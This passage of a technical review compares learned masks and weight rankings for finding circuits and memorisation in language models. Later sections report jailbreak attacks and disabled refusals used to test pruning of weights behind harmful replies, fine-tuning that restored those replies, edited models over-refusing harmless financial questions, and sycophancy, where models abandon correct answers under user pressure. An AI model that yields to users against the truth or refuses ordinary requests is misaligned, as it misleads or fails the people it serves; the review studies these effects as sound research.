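Chang and colleagues also did not train these masks directly for the test. They trained Hard Concrete and Slimming to find a few neurons with which the model could keep reciting the text, then removed those neurons. The masks' success is therefore harder to dismiss as overfitting than that of a mask trained to maximise the damage. It is probably the best evidence that learning a mask helps, at least for neurons.

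Act did poorly in the deletion test, yet it came second in the comparison by Sakarvadia and colleagues, which used the same passages and Pythia models. One likely reason is that they removed hundreds of passages at once. Harming other memorised passages counts against a method in the deletion test but in its favour in bulk removal, where those passages are also targets. A crude method that finds neurons involved in recitation in general may therefore do well at bulk removal but badly at finding the neurons behind one text.

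Related passages were especially hard to separate. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one postal address in GPT-2-XL, the model also became worse at reproducing other addresses. Removal had similar side effects for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no selection of neurons could separate them.

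### Memorised text that resembles everything else

*Memorization Sinks* tests how the type of text affects removal. The researchers trained models on 20,000 short children's stories, each seen once, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They tried to remove the memorised text with a learned mask over neurons (trained like Hard Concrete) and with IG.

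Removing the ordinary repeated stories did more damage than removing the random strings, with either method. IG erased the random strings very effectively but did not erase the stories well. The learned mask made both kinds of text less predictable to the model, but generally did more damage than IG to the model's predictions on new stories. This agrees with the deletion test, where IG erased less than the learned masks and did less harm.

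The noise that Sakarvadia and colleagues planted in their small models consists of random alterations, so it may be more like the random strings than a natural passage. Good results on that noise, from either family, could overstate how cleanly a method would remove a page of a novel.

*Memorization Sinks* also offers a theoretical reason for the difficulty. It proves that a simplified two-layer linear network, when trained, stores memorised text in the directions that serve general prediction rather than in separate ones. If large language models do the same, removing a passage will always cause some over-removal, which a learned mask can reduce but not eliminate.

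### Passages that the mask never saw

In the comparison by Sakarvadia and colleagues, every recitation figure for the Pythia models corresponds to a whole number of passages out of 505, the complete set for each model, so they apparently tested each method on the same passages they used to choose the weights.

This favours learned masks. A mask over Pythia 6.9B has billions of entries to adjust, while 505 passages of 40 tokens each provide only about 20,000 predictions to fit. Training could find a combination of weights that happens to disrupt exactly those predictions. A one-off ranking also uses the target passages, but it applies a fixed formula and can't adjust its selection to improve the result.

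Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested BalancedSubnet on passages it had not seen. They found 1,000 memorised passages in the training data of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model, and trained the mask on half of them. They then tested it on the other half and on 512 famous historical quotations reserved for testing.

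Their own edit ranks and removes directions in the weights, each a fixed pattern of change across a whole weight matrix. They ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model and recorded the inputs to each matrix $W$ and the gradients at its outputs. From these they computed two sets of directions, $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the outputs, and rewrote the matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top .$$

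Each term has an estimated curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how strongly the recorded gradients and inputs vary along the two directions. The edit keeps the highest-curvature terms that together make up 60% of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero. The reasoning is that many texts rely on the model's general abilities, so changing the directions behind those abilities strongly affects the average loss. Changing a direction that only one memorised passage uses barely affects the average loss, so its curvature is low.

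This method uses a score and a cut-off, but it is not tied to single weights. That partly addresses Braun and colleagues' objection that a mechanism may be spread thinly across many weights. Computing the scores requires no target passages, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. For comparison, they tried a simpler edit, removing the components of each matrix with the smallest singular values, which they found without using any text.

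| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Unseen training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Curvature ranking | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet did not overfit to individual passages, since it stopped the model from reciting 94% of passages the method had never seen, but it was much less effective on the quotations. The pattern was the same in a smaller OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 3% of unseen training passages and 57% of quotations after BalancedSubnet, compared with 2.8% and 27.7% after the curvature ranking.

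The quotations are easier to recite after an edit because the model has to produce only eight tokens correctly, versus 48 for the training passages. If the edited model had the same chance of an error at every token, a 6% success rate over 48 tokens would correspond to about 63% over eight, close to the observed 60%. But the model made errors earlier in the training passages than that calculation implies. Its output differed from the original by 86% of its length on average, while a constant error rate would give at most about 68%. Length also can't explain why the curvature ranking did so much better on the same quotations.

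Leaving the quotations intact is a fault if the goal is to stop the model reciting altogether, since that requires an edit that also affects texts nobody has listed. If the goal is to find the weights behind 500 particular passages, the quotations should survive, but so should the unseen training passages that BalancedSubnet removed. BalancedSubnet seems to have found either something the model uses to recite many passages from that source or a way to disrupt them all.

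Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model produced mostly nonsense on memorised passages and sometimes on ordinary text, which suggests that the editing disrupted the model. They attribute this to training that pushes the loss upwards. BalancedSubnet's target loss has no upper limit, which is consistent with their explanation.

Two other results are more favourable to BalancedSubnet. Moving the text within the prompt can bring back recitation after an edit. This raised the average length of exact recitation from 4.6 to 9.8 tokens for BalancedSubnet and from 6.6 to 13.3 for the curvature ranking, so the mask was not unusually dependent on exact prompts. On ordinary text, BalancedSubnet also kept the order of the model's most likely next tokens closer to the original than the curvature ranking did.

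Editing with the curvature ranking removed too much, which perplexity didn't reveal. The edited model kept only 66–74% of its original accuracy on arithmetic and 74–86% on questions that required recalling facts, though its logical reasoning was almost unaffected. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall, like memorised passages, rely on specialised directions that most text doesn't use, so removing rarely used directions would damage those abilities too.

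Merullo and colleagues' best BalancedSubnet setting also produced a good mask while removing only 0.15% of the weights it covered, compared with roughly 2–10% for the masks in the Pythia models. The models and passages differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are another reason to doubt that the larger masks contained only weights needed for the recitation.

Measuring recitation can't show how many of the selected weights were the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues built models with facts planted in known weights, which allow a direct check. Existing unlearning methods were close to chance at picking out those weights. For email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model, the best of these methods, SimNPO, had an AUC of 0.515, compared with 0.915 for a method that started with the correct locations. They didn't test BalancedSubnet or a one-off ranking of single weights, so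 how either would score is unknown.

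## Keeping only the selected parts: learned and ranked circuits

The experiments on memorised text test whether the selected weights are necessary, while research on circuits usually tests whether a small part of the model is sufficient. The sufficiency test compares learned masks and rankings more fairly in one respect, because both methods can choose from the same parts and produce circuits of the same size.

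Keeping only the selected parts is also a harder test for a ranking than removing them. A circuit often has to work with 97% or more of the parts missing, so interactions between parts that might not matter after removing 1,000 weights from billions could easily matter here.

### Nodes and edges

Circuit researchers describe a model as a graph. A node is a component, such as an attention head or a layer of neurons, and an edge carries one node's output to a later node. In a standard language model, each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs. Removing the edge from node $j$ to node $i$ takes $j$'s output out of $i$'s input, while other nodes still receive it.

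Many circuit studies replace the missing output with the value it would have on a slightly different prompt, rather than with zero. In a popular test, which the rest of this section calls the name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed a ball to" with "Anna". The altered prompt contains other names, so a removed edge carries information about the wrong people but otherwise behaves normally.

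Edges involve the same choice between ranking and learning as single weights, and the same problems of redundancy and cancellation. But a model has far fewer edges than weights. CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code, has 3.9 million edges and 13 billion weights. A mask over single weights has many more ways to fit a task, so if learned masks tend to fit too well, the problem should be at least as serious for weights as for edges.

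### Edge Pruning against a greedy search and a ranking

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing edges in GPT-2 small:

- ACDC is a greedy search. It goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the result by less than a set amount.
- EAP (edge attribution patching) is a ranking. An edge's score is the change in the value it carries, multiplied by the gradient at the node that receives it. This is the first-order score $-w_ig_i$ again, except that the value changes to the one from the altered prompt and not to zero.
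- Edge Pruning, their own method, learns a mask over the edges.

Edge Pruning freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a hard-concrete gate $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. If $y_j$ is node $j$'s normal output and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on the altered prompt, node $i$ reads

$$x_i=\sum_{j<i}\bigl(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr).$$

Training adjusts the gates to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full model's, measured by KL divergence. A penalty also pushes the share of removed edges towards a rising target. A cut-off then turns each gate into a 0 or a 1. Training with only edge gates had trouble removing enough edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of gates, each able to switch off every edge leaving a node.

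The next table gives results for the name task with 30 sentence templates, when each method kept 3.4% of the edges. Lower KL is better, and picking one of the two names at random would score about 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
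| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

EAP was over 100 times faster than Edge Pruning on 200 examples, but its circuit was much worse than guessing. More examples didn't help, which suggests that the problem is EAP's scoring formula rather than a shortage of data. Edge Pruning took about the same time however many examples it used, because it always ran for the same number of training steps.

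The learned mask's lead depended on the task. The three methods were much closer when the task used only one sentence template or only required choosing between "he" and "she", unless very few edges remained. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that simple approximations are good enough for simple tasks. On the harder version of the name task, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's best circuits with less than half as many edges. The researchers tested the circuits on examples that none of the methods had used to find them, a precaution missing from the Pythia comparison of memorised text.

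Two further tests compared the selected edges with known answers. Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits of two tiny models compiled from written programs. On circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small, it did about as well as ACDC. Edge Pruning's AUC was 0.83 and ACDC's was 0.81 on the name task, and they scored 0.92 and 0.96 on a task about years. So although Edge Pruning had a large lead in reproducing the model's predictions, it had no similar lead in finding the components that people had identified.

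Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges, under 0.03% of the total, answered 79% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. Finding the circuit took about 35 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors.

Repeated runs on GPT-2 small gave circuits of nearly equal quality, and pairs of runs shared between about 40% and 70% of the edges that either had selected. The single-weight masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained shared only 3–4%. Learned edge masks therefore seem much more repeatable, although the selected edges still vary between runs.

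### Gates that are usually open or shut

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, improved on the hard-concrete gate with a method called uniform gradient sampling. It keeps a number $\theta$ for each edge, an estimate of the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. On every run it draws a gate value $\alpha$ as follows, with $w=\theta(1-\theta)$:

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\text{a random number between 0 and 1} & \text{with probability } w,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } \theta-w/2,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-\theta-w/2.\end{cases}$$

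Only the partly open gates supply a gradient for $\theta$. Since $w$ is never above a quarter, on average at least three quarters of the gates are fully open or fully shut, which resembles the final circuit. By contrast, a hard-concrete gate with the settings described earlier and $a_i=0$ is partly open more than half the time.

On the name task, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit that did comparably well had about twice as many edges. Uniform gradient sampling also beat EAP and hard-concrete masks at every circuit size, on both tasks Li and Janson tried and with each of four ways of replacing the missing edges.

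Those replacements matter more than they might seem to. Li and Janson argue that ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that the model needs, but it can also insert a misleading value that the rest of the model treats as real. They call the second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D\bigl(M(x)\,\|\,M_a(x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

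where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the constant in place. For the median attention head or layer of neurons in GPT-2 small, this "optimal ablation" did only 11% as much damage on the name task as setting the output to zero. On their account, the other 89% came from spoofing, because the constant also carries no information about the prompt.

Setting a single weight to zero raises the same problem, although the percentage doesn't apply because this changes much less than setting a whole component's output to zero. Part of the damage after any ablation may come from pushing the model into an unfamiliar state, and a method that trains against ablation damage can learn to avoid that state or exploit it.

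### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A later and broader comparison does not show the clear advantage for learned masks that these early results suggest. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a public benchmark with four kinds of task and four models of up to 8 billion weights, and kept part of the test data secret. It ranked edges with EAP and with EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the normal and the altered prompt. For learned masks, it used uniform gradient sampling.

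The benchmark measures faithfulness with

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference for the correct answer, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the model does. The main score, CMD, is the average distance between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

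In late 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning, and also averaged the resulting scores with those from three rankings. The table combines the two sets of results. The last column gives the AUC for identifying the edges of a known circuit in a small model, where higher is better.

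| Method | GPT-2 small, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact effect of each edge alone | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
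| Average of rankings and Edge Pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG did best on average and that the learned mask was competitive where they could run it. The mask needed too much memory on the larger models. Its weak result on multiple-choice questions may be due to the small training set of 110 examples, which a mask could easily overfit.

Measuring each edge's effect exactly often gave a worse ranking than estimating it with gradients. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for the exact version because it was so slow, but they also point out that even exact effects don't capture what happens when several edges are missing. EAP-IG may partly avoid this problem because it shifts the whole input towards the altered prompt, so it takes its gradients while many edges are changing together.

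The benchmark and Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The CMD score gives equal weight to every circuit size from nothing to the whole model. Circuits with under 5% of the edges therefore account for only a twentieth of the score, and a method whose circuits fail completely below 3% but are perfect above that would score an excellent 0.03. Edge Pruning's lead was in circuits with roughly 0.5–7% of the edges. The benchmark also measures only the model's preference between two answers, while the KL divergence covers every word the model might produce.

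Other evidence fits this explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as the greedy search ACDC to reproduce a model's behaviour. Rankings seem good enough at finding a moderately large circuit that works, but much worse at finding the smallest one.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in the competition, and they did not compare running times. Another team did very well by improving the ranking, discarding edges whose scores changed sign when the team resampled the training examples. In practice, people often choose a method for its speed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes several of these methods, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

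### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits smaller by changing the model. They trained small language models on Python code, at first with no weights forced to zero, then with more and more forced to zero until the model reached a target sparsity. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and each edge in a circuit is a single weight, so these circuits are closer than most to the selections of weights in the rest of this report.

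The tasks were 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a learned mask picked out the nodes to keep, where a node could be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The procedure has six steps:

1. Give each node a number between −1 and 1, starting slightly above zero with some random noise. Keep the node if its number is positive.
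2. Run the task with the other nodes frozen at their average activity over the training data.
3. Add the task loss to a penalty for each node kept.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent, using a form of the straight-through estimator to get past the yes-or-no choice.
5. After training, search for the number of nodes that gives exactly the target loss of 0.15.
6. Rescale and shift the circuit's final output scores, because circuits are often overconfident or underconfident.

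The penalty in the third step addresses a weakness of Subnet and BalancedSubnet, which remove a fixed number of weights. But the fifth step can change the number of nodes substantially, so the final circuit may be one that never occurred during training. Gao and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the rescaling in the last step is justified in general.

On the same models, tasks and nodes, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a ranking of nodes by gradient attribution, at every target loss. However, the masks were tuned heavily, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, while a simple gradient ranking has little to tune. Gao and colleagues also tried hard-concrete gates, which did no better than their own method.

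Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same general performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so researchers can't apply the method to the largest models.

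### Learning a mask is a form of training

The main objection to learned masks is that training them may create a solution instead of finding one. Like ordinary training, mask training adjusts many numbers by gradient descent to lower a loss. The only difference is that each weight can either keep its original value or become zero.

The most striking evidence comes from untrained networks. Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image classifier with random weights and learned which connections to keep. The resulting network classified photographs as accurately as a smaller, fully trained one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) did the same for translation, reusing one layer of random weights with a different mask for each layer of the model. With trained word representations, the model reached 98% of a small trained model's score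 on one translation test. Neither random network could have contained the ability in any useful sense, so learning the mask must have supplied it.

Trained language models can also gain abilities this way. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* (ICML 2026) introduces Bit-Mask Tuning, a method that learns which weights to zero in one type of matrix. In the largest models tested, zeroing under 0.05% of the weights worked as well as retraining all of them, including on reasoning tasks.

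Even 0.05% of 8 billion weights is 4 million weights. Choosing 4 million weights out of 8 billion can encode about 50 million bits of information, which is more than enough to specify a new skill. By the same calculation, the choice of 1,041 edges in CodeLlama-13B can encode about 14,000 bits, while the correct answers to the 3,840 training examples contain at most 3,840 bits. That circuit also worked on new examples, so it hadn't just memorised the answers, but that result doesn't show whether it uses the model's own method or a different one that also works.

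A one-off ranking has much less room for producing a solution the full model doesn't use, because it applies a fixed formula and never adjusts its selection to lower the loss. But it can still yield circuits that do the task well without behaving like the model. The benchmark's second score averages $f$ itself, so a circuit that matches the full model's strength at every size scores 1. On the name task in Gemma-2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, EAP-IG scored 3.2. On average, its circuits favoured the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model does, presumably because the ablation removed parts that weaken that preference.

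### When pruned circuits differ from the model

An independent replication of the OpenAI experiments tested directly for invented solutions. It used small weight-sparse models trained on simple stories and three language tasks, and confirmed that such models usually have smaller circuits. It then ran four checks on the learned masks.

The most direct check used a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model would learn this rule from ordinary text, yet a mask that kept only about 30 nodes produced the required word more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. This difference is some reassurance that real abilities are easier to extract, but a small circuit with a low loss doesn't prove that the model had the ability.

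In the circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the mask removed the parts of an attention head that determine which words it attends to. This head focuses on the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names, so it did the task without a step that the full model uses.

Some nodes also changed function. One responded to male names in the full model, but in the circuit it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Studying only the circuit would therefore have given a wrong account of what these nodes do in the full model.

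The last check tested circuits on sentences about two people of the same gender. The training sentences all named one man and one woman, as in "when Leo was at the shop, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different pronouns only when the genders match. On those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero. Those circuits evidently used the second rule, which the full model can't be relying on.

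Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They argued that freezing nodes at unusual values should hurt performance much more often than help it, so it was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That is reasonable for a randomly chosen set of nodes, but training a mask involves searching through a huge number of sets for the rare ones that help.

The replication has limits. It set the missing nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used average activity instead, which may give more faithful ones. Part of the effect may come from normalisation, a step that rescales a model's internal signals to a standard size. With most nodes gone, this step can amplify a faint signal until it determines the answer. Preventing the extra amplification made the circuits larger, and made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation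 isn't a complete explanation. The replication also did not put a ranking through the same four checks, so it doesn't show whether rankings avoid the weakness it found in learned masks.

There is also good evidence that some circuits describe the full model. Gao and colleagues studied one that tracks how deeply a list of brackets is nested, and found that it averages a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The unpruned model failed this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction would probably have failed if the mechanism existed only in the pruned circuit. But the researchers had trimmed and adjusted this circuit by hand, so the learned mask alone doesn't account for the successful prediction.

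Bhaskar and colleagues checked Edge Pruning more broadly by removing each edge of a circuit in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, which could mean that the model has a backup for them or that the circuit uses them in a new way. The researchers warn that even a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

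If the same nodes are always ablated in the same way while the mask is training, the mask can select a combination whose errors happen to cancel. In response to the replication, a researcher who had seen similar behaviour when splitting weights into components recommended ablating a different random subset of the unselected nodes each time, or the subset that does the most harm. A circuit that keeps working under those conditions can't depend on one particular pattern of ablation.

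Another remedy is to train the mask so that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself and the model performs badly without it. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) does this with DiscoGP, a method that learns masks over single weights and edges together. The second requirement should make training less likely to build a new solution from parts that the model doesn't use for the task. This isn't guaranteed, because training could also meet that requirement by including a few weights that the whole model depends on.

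## Does removing the weights show that they were responsible?

A behaviour can disappear when weights are removed even if those weights did not produce it. The removal may have damaged the model as a whole, or removing other influential weights might have had the same effect. The removal may also have triggered a second behaviour, such as refusing to answer, that hides the first. Each possibility needs its own control.

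Orgad and colleagues ran several such controls in their study of harmful replies. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), ranks the weights once and spares those important for benign tasks. They applied it to three models trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. They selected the weights to remove using one collection of harmful requests and tested the edited models on another. Because the models normally refuse such requests, the tests used attacks designed to make them comply. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (a specific and fully compliant reply).

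Removing 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (at most about 320,000 in the largest model) cut these scores sharply. In five other families of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%, depending on the attack and the model.

### Random and next-ranked weights

For comparison, Orgad and colleagues zeroed random weights from the same matrices, matched to the selected weights in number and size. This left both harmful replies and general abilities almost unchanged. So the effect of removing the selected weights can't be explained by their number, their size or the matrices they came from.

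The random-removal control is easy to pass, because removing almost any single weight from such a large model has no visible effect. For the same reason, the selected set could contain thousands of irrelevant weights and the results would look the same. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence about any one weight in the set than about the set as a whole.

A stricter control keeps the top-ranked weights and removes a similar number ranked just below them. Removing these also reduced harmful replies, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference grew under stronger attacks and was larger in the Qwen models. In Llama, where the difference was small, removing the next-ranked weights harmed the model's ability to follow instructions more than removing the top-ranked ones did.

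The ranking therefore helps identify which weights matter most. But the weights ranked just below the cut-off matter too, so the method leaves in place some weights that support harmful replies.

### Lost ability or extra refusals

After the removal, the models refused more often. A refusal scores 0 whether or not the model could have given a harmful answer, so the lower scores might have come from the additional refusals alone.

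To check this, Orgad and colleagues also disabled the models' refusals. Harmful replies still fell sharply, so extra refusals can't be the whole explanation, but many remained in some cases. Under B-TAP, the strongest attack in this condition, Llama's average score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35.

With refusals disabled, the edited models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Their answers to trivia questions stayed about as coherent as before, so the damage was concentrated on harmful topics. It is unclear whether the missing weights had computed something that harmful replies need, or whether removing them pushed the model into an unfamiliar state whenever such a topic came up. The second possibility resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson found when they ablated larger components.

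### Other harms and other abilities

Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP had only removed what the models had learned about the topics in its examples. They selected weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, after excluding every example that also involved a second kind, such as privacy violations. They then tested the edited model on the second kind. Harmful replies fell substantially for almost every pair of harms. The sets of weights selected for different harms also overlapped considerably, but they barely overlapped with a set selected for trivia questions.

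The transfer between unrelated harms is good evidence that the selected weights support something common to harmful replies, but it doesn't show what that is. It could be a step in writing the reply, or something the model computes for any topic it has learned to refuse.

If B-TAP could separate any behaviour from the rest of a model, its success with harmful replies would reveal little about them. To test this, Orgad and colleagues used the method on factual recall, selecting weights using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Factual recall did not separate cleanly, since the models' ability to give harmful replies fell roughly in proportion to their factual accuracy.

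Factual recall is a somewhat unfair comparison, because harmful instructions depend on facts. Damaging a model's memory for facts should make its harmful replies worse, however well the method selects weights. A closer comparison would use another narrow behaviour that the model's other abilities don't depend on.

Applying B-TAP to the same behaviour at different stages of training avoids this problem. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to refuse, the method could reduce harmful replies by only 47.5% without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five percentage points. In the version with that training, the reduction was 92.2%. OLMo 3 7B, an openly released model with saved copies from each stage of training, shows a similar change. With refusals disabled and the limit on lost accuracy set at ten points, the reduction was 38.5% after training on example answers and 94.1%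 after further training to prefer better answers over worse ones.

If B-TAP could produce a separable set from any model, it should have done so at every stage of training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training, which aims to make models safe and helpful, concentrates the weights that harmful replies depend on. They add that a firm conclusion would need a controlled training experiment. The two Qwen models already showed strong separation before alignment training, which the researchers suggest is because the earlier training data included refusals.

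### Damage beyond the target

General tests showed only modest losses after the removal, but tests closer to the target behaviour showed much larger ones.

| Test | Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on reading and reasoning tests | Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 58% |
| Refuses harmless financial questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% |
| Apologises when asked harmless financial questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 73.0% |
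| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 99% |
| Labels a harmless request as harmful | Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 32% |

Qwen usually answered the financial questions after apologising, but Llama mostly declined. The retain set helps explain why B-TAP did not prevent this. It contained general instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out, so it did little to protect harmless behaviour that resembles the target. Bayazit and colleagues found the same weakness when they dropped the retain term for other facts.

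Orgad and colleagues argue that their account predicts these side effects, since the removed weights are tied to topics that the models have learned to refuse. They also found that the models kept much of their ability to explain harm, although refusals hid it. When they got Qwen2.5-14B to answer, a judge model rated its explanations 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0 before the removal. But removing weights that harmless financial advice depends on is over-removal, even if there is a good explanation for it.

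There is also evidence that the removal missed much of what harmful replies need. Further training on a small number of harmful examples largely restored harmful replies, although some of the new ones had the form of a harmful answer but little usable content. So few examples are unlikely to have retaught the models the subject matter, so most of it had probably survived the removal. A model that keeps only the selected weights collapses, so those weights can't produce harmful replies by themselves. It is more accurate to say that harmful replies depend on these weights than that the model stores the replies in them.

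### Giving in to users and accepting corrections

Shapira and colleagues also used B-TAP to study a form of sycophancy in which models give up correct answers under pressure from a user. Zeroing 1,000 weights reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices did not change either rate.

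Shapira and colleagues found that the edited models also became less responsive to sources described as reliable, such as experts, textbooks and online tools, even when the source was right and the model had been wrong. Neither the target set nor the retain set contained any examples of such sources. This result casts doubt on what had looked like a successful localisation.

This side effect can be measured by the log-odds of an answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. In the original Llama model, a correct statement from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 6.14. After the removal, it raised them by 2.86, which is 53% less. The effect of a user's wrong suggestion fell by only 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of correct statements from reliable sources fell by less (25%) than the effect of users' wrong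 suggestions (42%).

General damage is an unlikely cause, since the models kept their general abilities and could still work out the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. So they could still learn from what they read, but they changed their answers less readily.

Shapira and colleagues also selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only statements from reliable sources, and compared it with the sycophancy set. The table gives the percentage of weights that each pair of sets shares.

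| Set compared with the sycophancy weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with fresh examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Accepting information from reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Recalling facts | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Two random sets of 1,000 weights from billions would almost never share even one weight, so an overlap of about a third is large. The low overlap with factual recall also makes it unlikely that the shared weights are just the ones the models use to answer factual questions. However, the recall test used open questions and the other two sets came from multiple-choice questions, so weights that handle the answer options could account for part of the overlap. The retain set did include ordinary multiple-choice questions to protect such weights.

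Useful updating depended on some of the removed weights, so removing them was over-removal by definition. Both behaviours may also use one mechanism, and it is unclear whether a better selection of weights could have avoided the over-removal.

Shapira and colleagues favour a shared mechanism, in which sycophancy occurs when a model's general process for taking in new information counts a user's unsupported claim too heavily. Some of their support comes from experiments that change no weights. Instructions to be less agreeable, and a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, also tended to reduce sycophancy and useful updating together, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two reductions. The link therefore isn't just due to which weights B-TAP selected.

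A direct test would add reliable corrections to the retain set and repeat the selection. If sycophancy still fell and the corrections kept their influence, the original damage was avoidable. If no selection could reduce sycophancy without also weakening the corrections' influence, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger. Another test would be to remove only the two thirds of the sycophancy weights that aren't in both sets. Shapira and colleagues report neither experiment.

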